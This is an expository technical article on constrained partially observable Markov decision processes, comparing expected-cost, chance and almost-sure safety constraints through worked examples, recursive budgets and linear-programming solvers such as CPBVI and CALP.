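# Expected-cost, chance and almost-sure constraints in constrained POMDPs

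## Hidden state, beliefs and the cost of an action

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts over a series of steps without seeing the true state of its world. Instead, the agent gets observations, which may be noisy, and several states may produce the same observation. Researchers have applied the model to many problems, including robot navigation, aircraft collision avoidance, bridge inspection and spoken dialogue systems. In the standard form, the agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

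A designer can account for safety in a POMDP by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong, but someone must then decide how much reward to subtract for a crash. The designer can instead maximize reward subject to a separate limit on harm. This limit is usually a bound on expected cost, a bound on the probability of any violation, or a requirement that violations have probability zero. Under all three, whether an action does harm typically depends on the state, which the agent can't observe directly.

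### States, histories and policies

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in a large office building that sometimes overshoots when it turns and sometimes takes a corridor for a corner. Such a robot might be almost certain that it stands in the northeast corner of a floor, and have little idea whether the floor is the fourth or the seventh. A POMDP makes this kind of predicament exact. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, write the model as a tuple (S, A, O, T, R, Z, γ, b₀), whose parts are these:

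- S, A and O are finite sets of states s, actions a and observations o.
- T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s,a) is the immediate reward for taking a in s.
- Z(s′,a,o) is the probability of observing o after a has led to s′.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.
- b₀ is the initial belief, a probability distribution over the states at the start.

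At step t the world is in some state sₜ. The agent takes an action aₜ, the state changes according to T, and the agent receives an observation drawn according to Z. The agent must choose each action based only on its history hₜ = (a₀, o₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁), the sequence of its actions and observations so far.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs*, point out that policies in constrained POMDPs do not depend on the rewards or costs the agent actually incurs. An agent can therefore do damage and carry on without detecting it, unless the designer makes the damage show up in an observation.

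A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each history, while a randomized policy assigns each history a probability distribution from which the agent draws an action. In general, a policy needs memory, because a robot that reacted only to its latest observation would behave the same way in all corridors that look alike.

The usual objective is the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ)]. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret this objective as the expected total reward when the run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. With γ = 0.95, the agent behaves as if its run would last about twenty steps on average.

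### The belief update

Histories grow without limit, which makes them unwieldy to plan with. The belief replaces them. It is the probability distribution b over hidden states, given everything the agent has done and observed, and b(s) is the probability of state s. When the agent takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' theorem turns the old belief b into a new one:

b′(s′) = Z(s′,a,o) · Σₛ T(s,a,s′) b(s) / Pr(o | b,a)

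The sum is the probability of each next state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. The factor Z weights this probability by how likely the observation o is in that state, and dividing by the denominator, the overall probability of observing o, makes the results add up to 1.

An example from Kaelbling and colleagues has four squares in a row, with a goal on the third. The agent can recognize the goal but can't tell the other squares apart, and it starts with probability 1/3 on each of those. It tries to move east. The move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. After the move, the predicted probability of being at the goal is 1/3. If the agent does not observe the goal, that third drops out, and rescaling the rest gives the four squares probabilities of 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second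 eastward move, again without observing the goal, the last square has probability 0.736. The agent has learned a good deal about its position from not seeing the goal. But the probability of a non-goal square never falls to zero, because a failed move could always explain how the agent got there.

The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that once the agent has computed it correctly, the history gives no further information about the present state. Any POMDP is therefore equivalent to a fully observed Markov decision process (MDP) whose states are beliefs. The drawback is that there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

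### What an action costs from a belief

Add to the model a cost function C(s,a) ≥ 0, the harm done by taking action a in state s. The agent doesn't know s, so a planner that works with beliefs uses the average:

C(b,a) = Σₛ b(s) C(s,a)

Rewards are averaged over the belief in the same way. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks odd, because the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing it is in a good state. They justify it by noting that if T and Z describe the world accurately, b(s) is the true probability of being in s given the history, so the average is the true expected reward. The same argument applies to costs, and it also requires an accurate model. A wrong model gives a wrong belief, which can make the expected cost of a dangerous action look low.

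Even with a perfect model, the average does not show how an action's cost varies across states. An action that costs 0.1 in every state has the same average, C(b,a) = 0.1, as one that costs 1 in a state of probability 0.1 and nothing elsewhere. The first has a small, certain cost and the second has a one-in-ten chance of serious harm, but a planner given only the average cannot tell them apart. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) calls the average the "conventional definition" of a belief's cost. The alternative named in its title, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages over only the worst outcomes. Over the worst tenth of outcomes, the first action still scores 0.1 and the second scores 1. Most work on constrained POMDPs keeps the plain average, though, and relies on the constraint to protect against harm.

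### A passage that may be hazardous

The following problem can be worked out by hand. An agent must either cross a passage or take a detour. The passage is hazardous with probability 0.1 and clear otherwise. Crossing gives a reward of 10 if the passage is clear. If it is hazardous, crossing gives a reward of 0 and counts as a failure. The detour gives a reward of 4 and never fails. Before choosing, the agent may inspect the passage once, which reduces its reward by 1. The inspection result is correct with probability 0.9, whether the passage is hazardous or clear.

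In the notation above, the hidden state is either clear or hazardous, and the actions are cross, detour and inspect. The state must also record whether the agent has used up its inspection, but the agent knows this. The only nonzero cost is C(hazardous, cross) = 1. The run ends when the agent crosses or detours, so discounting is unnecessary and γ = 1.

The set-up resembles the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, in which an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Listening gives a reward of −1 and is right 85 percent of the time. Opening the correct door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Because the harm is represented as a negative reward, the risk the agent accepts depends on the designer's choice of 100. In the passage problem, a failed crossing gives zero reward, and a separate cost records the failure.

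Crossing without an inspection has an average reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 4 for the detour. An agent that maximized only reward would cross without inspecting and fail in one run out of ten.

Now suppose the agent inspects. The passage does not change during the inspection, so the belief update only reweights the two states. A "clear" reading can come from a clear passage read correctly, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or from a hazardous one misread, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Its total probability is 0.82, so it lowers the hazard probability to 0.01/0.82, about 0.012. A "hazardous" reading can come from a hazardous passage read correctly or a clear one misread, each with probability 0.09, so it raises the hazard probability to exactly 0.5. The probability is no higher, even though the instrument is right nine times out of ten, because hazards are rare enough that false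 alarms are as likely as true ones.

The cost function is 1 on a failed crossing and 0 everywhere else, so the averaged cost of crossing is the hazard probability: 0.1 before any inspection, then 0.012 or 0.5 depending on the reading. Weighted by how often each reading occurs, the two later figures average to 0.1 again, because the inspection doesn't make the passage safer. It does let the agent act differently after each reading. Neither reading brings the hazard probability down to zero, so crossing after either one would violate a requirement that failures never occur.

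### Three ways to write the requirement

Let F be the set of failures, meaning the state-action pairs that count as violations. In the passage problem it has one member, crossing while the passage is hazardous. The three constraints on a policy π are then:

- Expected cost within a budget ĉ: E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ,aₜ) | π, b₀ ] ≤ ĉ
- Chance of any violation at most Δ: Pr[ (sₜ,aₜ) ∈ F for some t | π, b₀ ] ≤ Δ
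- Almost-sure safety: Pr[ (sₜ,aₜ) ∈ F for some t | π, b₀ ] = 0

A POMDP with an expected-cost constraint is known as a constrained POMDP, or CPOMDP. The chance constraint here follows *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024), which takes its chance-constrained model from *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016). *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) studies the almost-sure constraint and adds the requirement that the agent reach a goal with probability one.

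Expected-cost and chance constraints are closely related. For the chance constraint, Moss and colleagues compute an action's immediate failure probability the same way as an expected cost, by averaging over the belief, with 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, note that expected cost equals the probability of failure when costs are 0 or 1, there is no discounting, and a run stops at the first failure. The passage problem meets those conditions. If any of them changes, for example because costs recur or later ones are discounted, expected cost no longer equals the probability of failure.

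All three formulas evaluate a policy from the starting belief, before anything has happened. But an agent goes through a single run, with one sequence of readings, and by the end it has either failed or not. Poupart and colleagues state that the actual discounted cost may exceed the budget, since the budget applies only to the average. We should therefore ask what each constraint guarantees about a single run, including one in which the agent has just received an unfavorable reading.

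### Why solvers approximate

Finding the best policy is very hard even without constraints. Fully observed problems can be solved in polynomial time, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects an efficient general algorithm for it. They also found that even unlimited computation in advance would probably not help, because acting optimally would still take too much time or memory during the run.

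Infinite-horizon problems are harder. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) showed in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether a good enough policy exists. Their result covers discounted and undiscounted rewards, as well as problems of avoiding certain states. For undiscounted objectives, even the approximate versions are undecidable. With discounting, a long enough finite horizon can approximate the infinite one as closely as desired, because rewards far in the future hardly count.

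The almost-sure safety problem that Junges and colleagues work with is EXPTIME-complete. It is hard but decidable, because only the set of possible states matters and not their exact probabilities. For expected-cost and chance constraints, practical solvers approximate by working with a sample of beliefs, searching a limited number of steps ahead, or truncating the history. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) truncate the history in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, and point out that an agent that also has to learn the model may need exponentially many samples in the worst case. An approximation can get the cost wrong as easily as the reward, so a policy that looks feasible can break its constraint in use.

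### Where the constrained POMDP came from

Researchers first studied constraints in fully observed problems. The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph on constrained Markov decision processes, whose central tool is a linear program with countably many variables. In *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs* (2008), Isom, Meyn and Braatz set out to handle constraints when the state is hidden. They could not apply Altman's results directly because a POMDP recast in terms of beliefs has uncountably many states, so they adapted existing dynamic programming methods for ordinary POMDPs.

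Isom and colleagues gave three motivating applications, each of which requires a bound on a probability. The first is quickest change detection, which means raising an alarm as soon as possible after a process changes while limiting the probability of a false alarm. The second is the maintenance of bridges and airframes, where imperfect inspections leave the true damage unknown and the owner wants a failure probability of, say, "no more than one in a million". The third is radio spectrum sharing, for which Zhao and Swami had already proposed a constrained POMDP in 2007, with a limit on the probability of colliding with the channel's primary user. Isom and colleagues nonetheless wrote the general constraint as a bound on an expected sum of costs. In the change-detection case, they assigned a cost of 1 to an alarm raised too early, so that the expected sum equals the false-alarm probability.

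Unlike the modern version, theirs required the bound to hold from every possible starting state and was limited to deterministic policies. Kim and colleagues instead measured the budget from a single initial belief and showed that a randomized policy can then earn more reward than any deterministic one.

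## Budgets on expected discounted cost

Solving a constrained POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected discounted cost stays within the budget ĉ. If V_C(b) is the expected discounted sum of costs from belief b onward under a given policy, the constraint is V_C(b₀) ≤ ĉ, where b₀ is the initial belief.

A designer concerned about several kinds of harm can give each its own cost function and budget, and a feasible policy must stay within every budget. If the lowest expected discounted cost achievable from b₀ exceeds ĉ, no feasible policy exists.

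In a grid problem that Zaccaria and colleagues solved in 2026, adding a budget nearly halved the expected cost and reduced the reward by 12 percent. Without a constraint, their planner earned a reward of 3.898 at an expected cost of 1.302. With a budget of about 0.692, it earned 3.426 at a cost of 0.684.

### What the average covers

The expectation averages over everything that can differ between runs: the hidden state, the observations, and any random choices the policy makes. Low-cost runs can therefore offset high-cost ones. In the passage problem, a budget of 0.05 applies to the share of runs that fail, not to any single run.

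Poupart and colleagues advise against limiting the actual cost instead of the expected cost. Such a limit means that the probability of exceeding the budget must be zero, and a designer can rarely rule out a robot crash or a system failure completely. Often no policy satisfies the limit, or the ones that do are so conservative that they perform badly most of the time.

For some uses, the average cost is the right quantity to limit. Kim and colleagues test their solver on a telephone ticketing system that must work out a caller's origin and destination through unreliable speech recognition. Each dialogue turn reduces the reward by 1, and issuing a wrong ticket incurs a cost of 1. For an operator who handles thousands of calls, a budget of 0.05 is roughly a cap on the share of callers who get the wrong ticket. When Kim and colleagues tightened the budget from 0.2 to 0.05, the system asked more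 questions before it issued a ticket. In *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*, Walraven and Spaan (2018) let several agents share one budget. For example, an owner who maintains many bridges can use money saved on one to maintain another.

Walraven and Spaan object to the discounting. With γ = 0.95, a liter of fuel burned at step 30 counts as about a fifth of a liter, so a budget on discounted fuel is hard to interpret. Their model has a fixed number of steps and adds up costs without discounting.

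### A bound that applies only at the start

The inequality constrains the expected cost only from b₀. A policy can therefore be feasible even if the agent may later reach a belief from which the expected cost is far above ĉ, as long as that belief is improbable enough or other histories have low enough costs. For example, if ĉ = 5 and there is no discounting, a history with probability 0.01 could lead to an expected cost of 500, provided that all other histories have zero cost.

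*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) criticizes two existing planners that impose the averaged constraint only at the root of their search trees. It concludes that such an average "is not sufficient to assure safety".

Researchers did not always see this as a defect. The 2008 algorithm of Isom and colleagues discarded any partial plan that broke the budget at any step of the computation. Kim and colleagues criticized it as too strict, since a policy can satisfy the long-run constraint without satisfying it at every step, and the discarded plans might have been part of the best policy. They were right about the problem as defined, but thirteen years later other researchers deliberately reintroduced a version of the stricter requirement.

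Because the bound applies at the start, the best policy also depends on the initial state distribution. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is optimal from every state. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which adding a constraint makes this false. The agent's only real decision is whether to go left when it is in the left-hand state, and the best probability of going left changes with the probability of having started there, even when the model and budget stay the same.

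### Why the best policy may have to randomize

Kim and colleagues construct a small problem in which no deterministic policy is optimal. An agent starts in a good state and can either wait or act. Each time it waits, the state has a 10 percent chance of turning bad permanently, and the agent cannot tell from its observations whether this has happened. The agent can act only once, at a cost of 1, and receives a reward of 1 if the state is still good and 0 otherwise.

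Take γ = 0.9 and ĉ = 0.95. Acting immediately costs 1, which is over the budget. A deterministic policy has to wait at least one step, after which acting has a discounted cost of 0.9 and an expected discounted reward of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Now let the agent act immediately with probability 0.95 and otherwise never act at all. Its expected cost is exactly 0.95, and so is its expected reward. (In nineteen runs out of twenty, of course, the actual cost is 1.)

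We can plot each deterministic policy as a point, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical. "Never act" is at (0, 0), "act now" at (1, 1), and "wait one step, then act" at (0.9, 0.81). Choosing randomly between two policies gives a point on the line segment between them, and the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes above the third point. The budget is a vertical line at 0.95. The agent's best option is the highest achievable point on or to the left of that line, which here is a mixture of "never act" and "act now".

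Walraven and Spaan formulate the choice of policy as a linear program, an optimization in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Its variables are the probabilities of using each possible policy. With one agent and one budget, it has two constraints: the average cost must not exceed ĉ, and the probabilities must add up to 1. A linear program always has an optimal solution with no more nonzero variables than constraints, so the agent needs to randomize between at most two policies. It draws one before the run and follows it to the end.

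For fully observed models with K budgets, a standard result that Kim and colleagues take from Altman is that some optimal policy has at most K randomizations in total. Choosing randomly between two actions in a state counts as one randomization, and choosing among three counts as two. With a single budget, some optimal policy therefore randomizes between two actions in at most one state and takes a fixed action in every other state.

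*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends the result to models with countably many states. This extension applies when beliefs are treated as states, because an agent with finitely many actions and observations can reach only countably many beliefs from b₀.

In some models, the environment is random enough that the agent doesn't need to randomize its actions. Kim and colleagues cite a theorem that deterministic policies suffice when no single starting state or transition outcome has positive probability. The theorem doesn't apply to their problem, because the agent starts from one known belief and each action can lead to only finitely many next beliefs.

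Randomizing between the two policies raises a safety problem, because typically one has an expected cost above the budget and the other below it. An agent that draws the higher-cost policy then executes a plan that would be infeasible by itself. An observation can have the same effect as the random draw, even under a deterministic policy.

### A rover and two tunnels

Ho and colleagues show this with a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, and driving over rocks damages the wheels at a cost of 10. The rover's sensor is right 80 percent of the time. If it reports rocks in A, the probability of rocks there is therefore 0.8 and the expected cost of entering is 8. If it reports no rocks, the expected cost is 2. The budget is 5, and costs are not discounted.

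In the simplified version used for the calculation, committing to tunnel B at the outset earns 10 and costs 5. If the rover instead approaches and takes a reading, entering A earns 12 whatever the reading. The two readings are equally likely, so always entering A has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. Both plans use the whole budget, but always entering A earns more, so the optimal policy sends the rover into A even when the reading indicates that A is probably full of rocks.

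Suppose the rover replans after a bad reading. It has incurred no cost so far, so its budget is still 5. Entering A would incur a cost of 8, which is infeasible, so the new plan takes B, which has a lower cost at that point but earns much less. When Ho and colleagues simulated a rover that replanned in this way, it earned 6.12 on average, less than the 10 it would have earned by committing to B at the outset. The original plan's value of 12 assumed that the rover would enter A even after a bad reading, which it does not do when it replans.

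Bellman's principle of optimality fails in this example. The principle states that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal for the situation the agent has reached, and most planning algorithms rely on it to solve each later situation separately and work backward. Here, whether the rover may enter A after a bad reading depends on the cost it would have incurred after a good one. If that cost were 3 instead of 2, always entering A would have an expected cost of 5.5 and exceed the budget, though nothing about the bad reading would have changed.

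Ho and colleagues call this behavior "stochastic self-destruction" and concede that it is mathematically correct, in that the policy meets the constraint as written. Whether that is a problem depends on who bears the cost. An owner of a thousand rovers who cares about total wear should send them all into A, since they earn more for the same damage. For the owner of one rover, the policy is hard to defend because it ignores a warning on the grounds that the warning might not have come.

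### Carrying the remaining budget forward

Their remedy is the recursively constrained POMDP, or RC-POMDP, in which the budget must hold at every history the policy can reach. Let W(hₜ) be the discounted total of the expected costs C(b,a) along the history so far. The policy must satisfy

W(hₜ) + γᵗ V_C(bₜ) ≤ ĉ

so that what the agent has already spent, plus what it expects to spend from here, never exceeds the original budget. Subtracting W(hₜ) and dividing by γᵗ turns this into V_C(bₜ) ≤ d(hₜ), where d is the remaining budget:

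d(h₀) = ĉ

d(hₜ₊₁) = ( d(hₜ) − C(bₜ,aₜ) ) / γ

With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 5, an action with an expected cost of 1.4 leaves 3.6. The budget at the next step is then 3.6 / 0.9 = 4, because costs from that step on are discounted by 0.9. Kim and colleagues used the same recursion in 2011, under the name "admissible cost", to guide their search for ordinary CPOMDP policies. Ho and colleagues required policies to stay within the budget it gives.

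In the cave, approaching the tunnels has zero cost, so the rover has a remaining budget of 5 after either reading. Entering A after a bad reading would have a cost of 8, so it is no longer allowed. The best remaining plan is to commit to B at the start, for a reward of 10.

Randomization also no longer helps. Suppose a policy randomizes between two actions at some history. Each action leads to its own histories, and the constraint must hold at all of them, so unused budget under one action can't offset an excess under the other. Each action must therefore be admissible on its own, and the agent loses nothing by always taking the one with the higher expected reward. Ho and colleagues apply this argument at each history in turn and prove that, if any admissible policy exists, some deterministic policy is optimal.

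They also recover Bellman's principle. The belief and the remaining budget together, (b, d), contain everything about the past that matters for the rest of the run, so an agent that replans from that pair finds a plan exactly as good as the one it was already following. Dynamic programming is therefore possible again, provided the computation starts from the correct set of pairs for which an admissible policy exists.

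### What the stricter constraint costs

Ho and colleagues built a solver, ARCS, that grows a tree of histories, each with its own remaining budget, and prunes branches where no admissible policy can exist. They compared it with two versions of CGCP, Walraven and Spaan's column-generation method. One was adapted to discounted problems without a fixed end, and the other replans at every step. The test problems included the cave, a tiger problem in which listening has a cost, a larger set of tunnels, and RockSample, where a robot on a grid decides which rocks to sample. The violation rate is the share of simulated runs in which the remaining budget d fell below zero.

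| Problem (budget) | CGCP: violation rate / reward / cost | CGCP with replanning | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave (5) | 51% / 12.00 / 5.19 | 0% / 6.12 / 3.25 | 0% / 10.00 / 5.00 |
| Tiger (3) | 75% / −1.69 / 3.00 | 14% / −2.98 / 2.93 | 0% / −5.75 / 2.98 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks (1) | 51% / 10.43 / 0.51 | 78% / 1.68 / 0.72 | 0% / 6.52 / 0.52 |
| RockSample, 7 rocks (1) | 41% / 11.98 / 1.00 | 18% / 9.64 / 0.99 | 0% / 11.77 / 0.95 |
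| RockSample, 8 rocks (1) | 36% / 10.78 / 0.95 | 20% / 11.17 / 0.93 | 0% / 6.61 / 0.96 |
| Tunnels (1) | 50% / 1.61 / 1.01 | 31% / 1.22 / 0.68 | 0% / 1.03 / 0.44 |

The zeros in the last column are expected because ARCS enforces the condition that the violation rate measures. In the first column, between a third and three quarters of CGCP's runs exceeded the budget along the way, even though its average costs are at or below the budget, within sampling error. The cave is therefore not an unusual case. Replanning reduced the violations in most problems but raised them in one, and it lowered the reward in five of the six.

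ARCS earned 2 percent less reward than CGCP on the seven-rock problem and 39 percent less on the eight-rock one. Some of the larger gap probably comes from the solver rather than the constraint. When Ho and colleagues raised the budget to 1,000, too high to restrict anything, ARCS reached only 15.3 on the seven-rock problem after 1,000 seconds, compared with 24.0 for CGCP. ARCS stores a separate value for every history, whereas CGCP can use value estimates at one belief to improve those at others. ARCS may also never terminate, but if it does, the policy it returns is admissible and close to optimal.

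The recursive constraint can also be too strict. If the rover had no tunnel B and had to enter A whatever the reading, the average cost would still be 5, which satisfies the ordinary constraint. The recursive one would fail after a bad reading, so the problem would have no admissible policy. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with fully observed models, divides the budget differently. It first gives each possible next state the lowest expected cost that the agent can achieve from there, then shares what is left equally. For the rover with one tunnel, this would allot 8 after a bad reading, to cover the cost it can't avoid, and 2 after a good one.

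Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, bound the expected cost of every continuation by an amount that depends on the current state. They too assume that the agent sees the state. Under these constraints, policies that depend only on the current state can be suboptimal, and finding even a nearly optimal policy of that kind is NP-hard. If policies can also use the history, their polynomial-time algorithm comes as close as desired to the best reward, and the amount by which it exceeds each bound can be made as small as desired. No comparable result exists for hidden states, but Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, let the weight that a planner puts on cost vary with the history, and report safer outcomes.

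### The charge is still an estimate

These fixes address the averaging over observations and coin tosses, but not the averaging over the hidden state. Suppose the rover gets a good reading and enters tunnel A. The expected cost is 2, well within the remaining budget of 5, but the actual cost is 0 four times in five and 10, twice the rover's entire budget, one time in five. Both versions of the constraint allow this, and a run that cost 10 would not count as a violation in the benchmark table.

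The recursion also doesn't correct the remaining budget afterward, because it subtracts C(bₜ,aₜ), which is computed from the agent's belief before it acted. If a violent jolt then reveals that the rover has just driven over rocks, its belief changes but the amount subtracted stays at 2, and it continues as if it had 3 left. Kim and colleagues mention a possible extension that adds the costs actually incurred so far to the state.

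That is easy when the agent can observe how much of its budget it has used. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents whose budgets cover steps, tokens or calls to outside software. The system counts these exactly, subtracts them after each turn, and writes the remaining budget into the text the agent reads. Damage that depends on a hidden state cannot be counted this way. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints "remain on expectation", and suggest that bounding the probability of harm would suit some applications better.

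## Computing budgeted policies in advance with linear programs

When the constraint is a budget on expected cost, a designer can compute the whole policy before the agent starts, and the standard tool is a linear program. Treating beliefs as states turns a constrained POMDP into a constrained MDP. If the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, a single linear program solves this MDP exactly.

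### A program over occupancies

The program's variables are occupancies. The occupancy y(b,a) is the discounted expected number of times that the policy takes action a in belief b. Poupart and colleagues set out the program as follows, where a sum without a subscript runs over all beliefs and actions:

- Maximize the expected reward: Σ y(b,a) R(b,a)
- Flow constraint, for every belief b′: Σₐ y(b′,a) = δ(b′,b₀) + γ Σ y(b,a) Pr(b′ | b,a)
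- Cost constraint: Σ y(b,a) C(b,a) ≤ ĉ
- All occupancies nonnegative: y(b,a) ≥ 0

Here δ(b′,b₀) is 1 if b′ is the starting belief and 0 otherwise, and Pr(b′ | b,a) is the total probability of the observations that turn b into b′. The flow constraint requires the discounted number of visits to a belief to equal the number of starts there plus the number of arrivals from other beliefs. Without it, the program could put all its weight on the belief with the highest reward, whether or not the agent can reach it.

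The policy follows by rescaling the occupancies at each belief so that they add up to 1:

π(a | b) = y(b,a) / Σₐ′ y(b,a′)

If two actions have positive occupancy at the same belief, the policy randomizes between them.

In the problem where an agent may act once, at a cost of 1, while the state may turn bad unnoticed, the solution for γ = 0.9 and ĉ = 0.95 has y(b₀,act) = 0.95 and y(b₀,wait) = 0.05. The flow constraint then allows 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 visits to the next belief, where the agent waits, as it does at every later belief. Rescaling these values into probabilities gives the policy found earlier, which acts immediately with probability 0.95 and otherwise never acts.

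Even this three-state problem has infinitely many reachable beliefs. Each wait lowers the probability that the state is still good, from 1 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, so waiting never produces the same belief twice. The full linear program would need infinitely many variables, so a practical solver has to work with a finite set of beliefs.

### The price of a unit of cost

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. The dual of the occupancy program has one variable V(b) for each belief and one multiplier λ ≥ 0 for the budget. It minimizes V(b₀) + λĉ, subject to the following condition for every belief and action:

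V(b) ≥ R(b,a) − λ C(b,a) + γ Σ_b′ Pr(b′ | b,a) V(b′)

For a fixed λ, this is the dynamic-programming condition for an ordinary POMDP with reward R − λC. The multiplier is therefore a penalty on cost, which the program derives from the budget so that a designer doesn't have to guess it. It also measures how much more reward the agent could earn per unit of a slight increase in the budget.

In the example, λ = 1. Acting immediately is then worth 1 − 1 = 0, the same as never acting, and every other plan is worth less. The dual value is 0 + 1 × 0.95 = 0.95, which matches the best achievable reward.

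Knowing the right Lagrange multiplier isn't enough to determine the right policy. The best plan is to act immediately, at a cost of 1, if the multiplier is below 1, and never to act if it is above 1. At exactly 1 the two plans tie, and a solver for ordinary POMDPs may return either one. Using a budget of 0.95 fully requires a further step to calculate how to mix them.

### Constrained point-based value iteration

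Constrained point-based value iteration (CPBVI), a 2011 solver by Kim and colleagues, uses many small linear programs instead of a single large one. It builds plans backward, one step at a time. For each plan, it stores a vector of expected rewards and a vector of expected costs, each with one entry per hidden state. Averaging a vector over a belief gives the plan's expected reward or cost from that belief.

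An exact method must keep every plan that could be useful at some belief, and the number of candidates can grow very quickly with each added step. CPBVI keeps only plans that are useful at a sample of pairs (b,d), where b is a belief and d is the remaining budget. At each pair, a linear program finds the mixture of plans with the highest expected reward whose expected cost is at most d. With K budgets, at most K + 1 plans in the mixture need positive weight, which limits how many plans the solver has to store.

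CPBVI's weak point is how it divides the budget between observations. Finding the best division would mean considering every combination of plans, so it gives each observation the same remaining budget. In the rover's cave, this rules out always entering tunnel A, although the ordinary constraint allows it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ideally the solver would not limit each observation this way, but report that the resulting plans were good enough in practice.

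### CALP, step by step

Poupart and colleagues introduced the solver CALP (constrained approximate linear programming) in 2015. It modifies the occupancy program by replacing the infinite set of reachable beliefs with a finite set B̂. This set must include the corner beliefs, each of which assigns probability 1 to a single state. Every belief is a weighted average of corner beliefs, so any belief outside B̂ can be written as a weighted average of beliefs in B̂.

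Usually many such averages exist. For each belief b that the agent could reach in one step from B̂, CALP chooses the weights wᵢ on the members bᵢ by solving a small linear program:

minimize Σᵢ wᵢ ‖b − bᵢ‖², subject to Σᵢ wᵢ bᵢ = b, Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and wᵢ ≥ 0

The objective favors members of B̂ that are close to b. If bᵃᵒ is the belief that follows action a and observation o, and w(b′,bᵃᵒ) is the weight this program puts on b′, the approximate transition function is

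P̃r(b′ | b,a) = Σₒ Pr(o | b,a) w(b′,bᵃᵒ)

In the approximate model, the agent moves to one of the nearby members of B̂ instead of bᵃᵒ itself, with probability equal to that member's weight. CALP puts this transition function into the occupancy program and solves the program.

The result is a finite-state controller, a policy that tracks a current node instead of a belief, with one node for each member of B̂. At the node for belief b, the agent draws an action from π(a | b), receives an observation, and draws the next node using the interpolation weights. The agent doesn't need to update a belief during the run, so the controller suits devices with little computing power.

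### Why the program is too optimistic

In the passage problem, suppose B̂ contains only the hazard probabilities 0, 0.1 and 1 for an agent that has already used its inspection. After a "hazardous" reading, the true probability is 0.5, which CALP replaces by interpolation with a 5/9 chance of 0.1 and a 4/9 chance of 1. If the budget allows, the program's policy crosses at 0.1 and takes the detour at 1. Not counting the inspection itself, the program calculates an expected reward of 5/9 × 9 + 4/9 × 4 = 6.78 and an expected cost of 5/9 × 0.1 = 0.056.

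A real agent running this controller moves to one of the two nodes at random, without learning anything about the passage. It still crosses five times in nine, but the hazard probability is 0.5 whenever it does. Its true expected reward is 4.56 and its expected cost is 5/9 × 0.5 = 0.278, five times what the program calculated. In effect, the program's calculation gives the agent information about the hazard that it never observed.

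CALP can calculate the controller's exact expected reward and cost by solving a system of |B̂| × |S| linear equations. The unknowns are the occupancies of node-state pairs, because the belief attached to a node may be wrong about the hidden state. The equations are much like the flow constraint but use the real transition and observation probabilities.

### What Poupart and colleagues prove

The approximate program's value is an upper bound on the best reward achievable within the budget. Let λ be the multiplier that the program finds. A feasible policy costs at most ĉ, so its reward is at most λĉ plus the best value of the ordinary POMDP with reward R − λC. Interpolation can only overestimate that value, because free information cannot lower the best value an agent can achieve on a single objective. The program's value is λĉ plus this overestimate, so no feasible policy can have a higher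 reward.

The exact reward of a feasible controller is, in turn, a lower bound on the optimum. If the two bounds are equal, the controller is optimal. The controller must be feasible because an over-budget policy can have a higher reward than any policy within the budget.

No such one-sided guarantee exists for cost. Suppose the cost of every action equals its reward, and ĉ is the highest reward that the approximate program can reach. The program then computes a cost of exactly ĉ. If the controller earns less reward than the program computes, its true cost is also below ĉ. Now suppose the cost is a large constant minus the reward, and ĉ is again the cost that the program computes. The same shortfall in reward puts the true cost above ĉ.

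When a controller's exact cost exceeds the budget ĉ, Poupart and colleagues solve the program again with a smaller bound and evaluate the new controller exactly. They adjust the bound by binary search until the true cost matches ĉ. The final policy respects the budget, but finding it requires solving the program several times.

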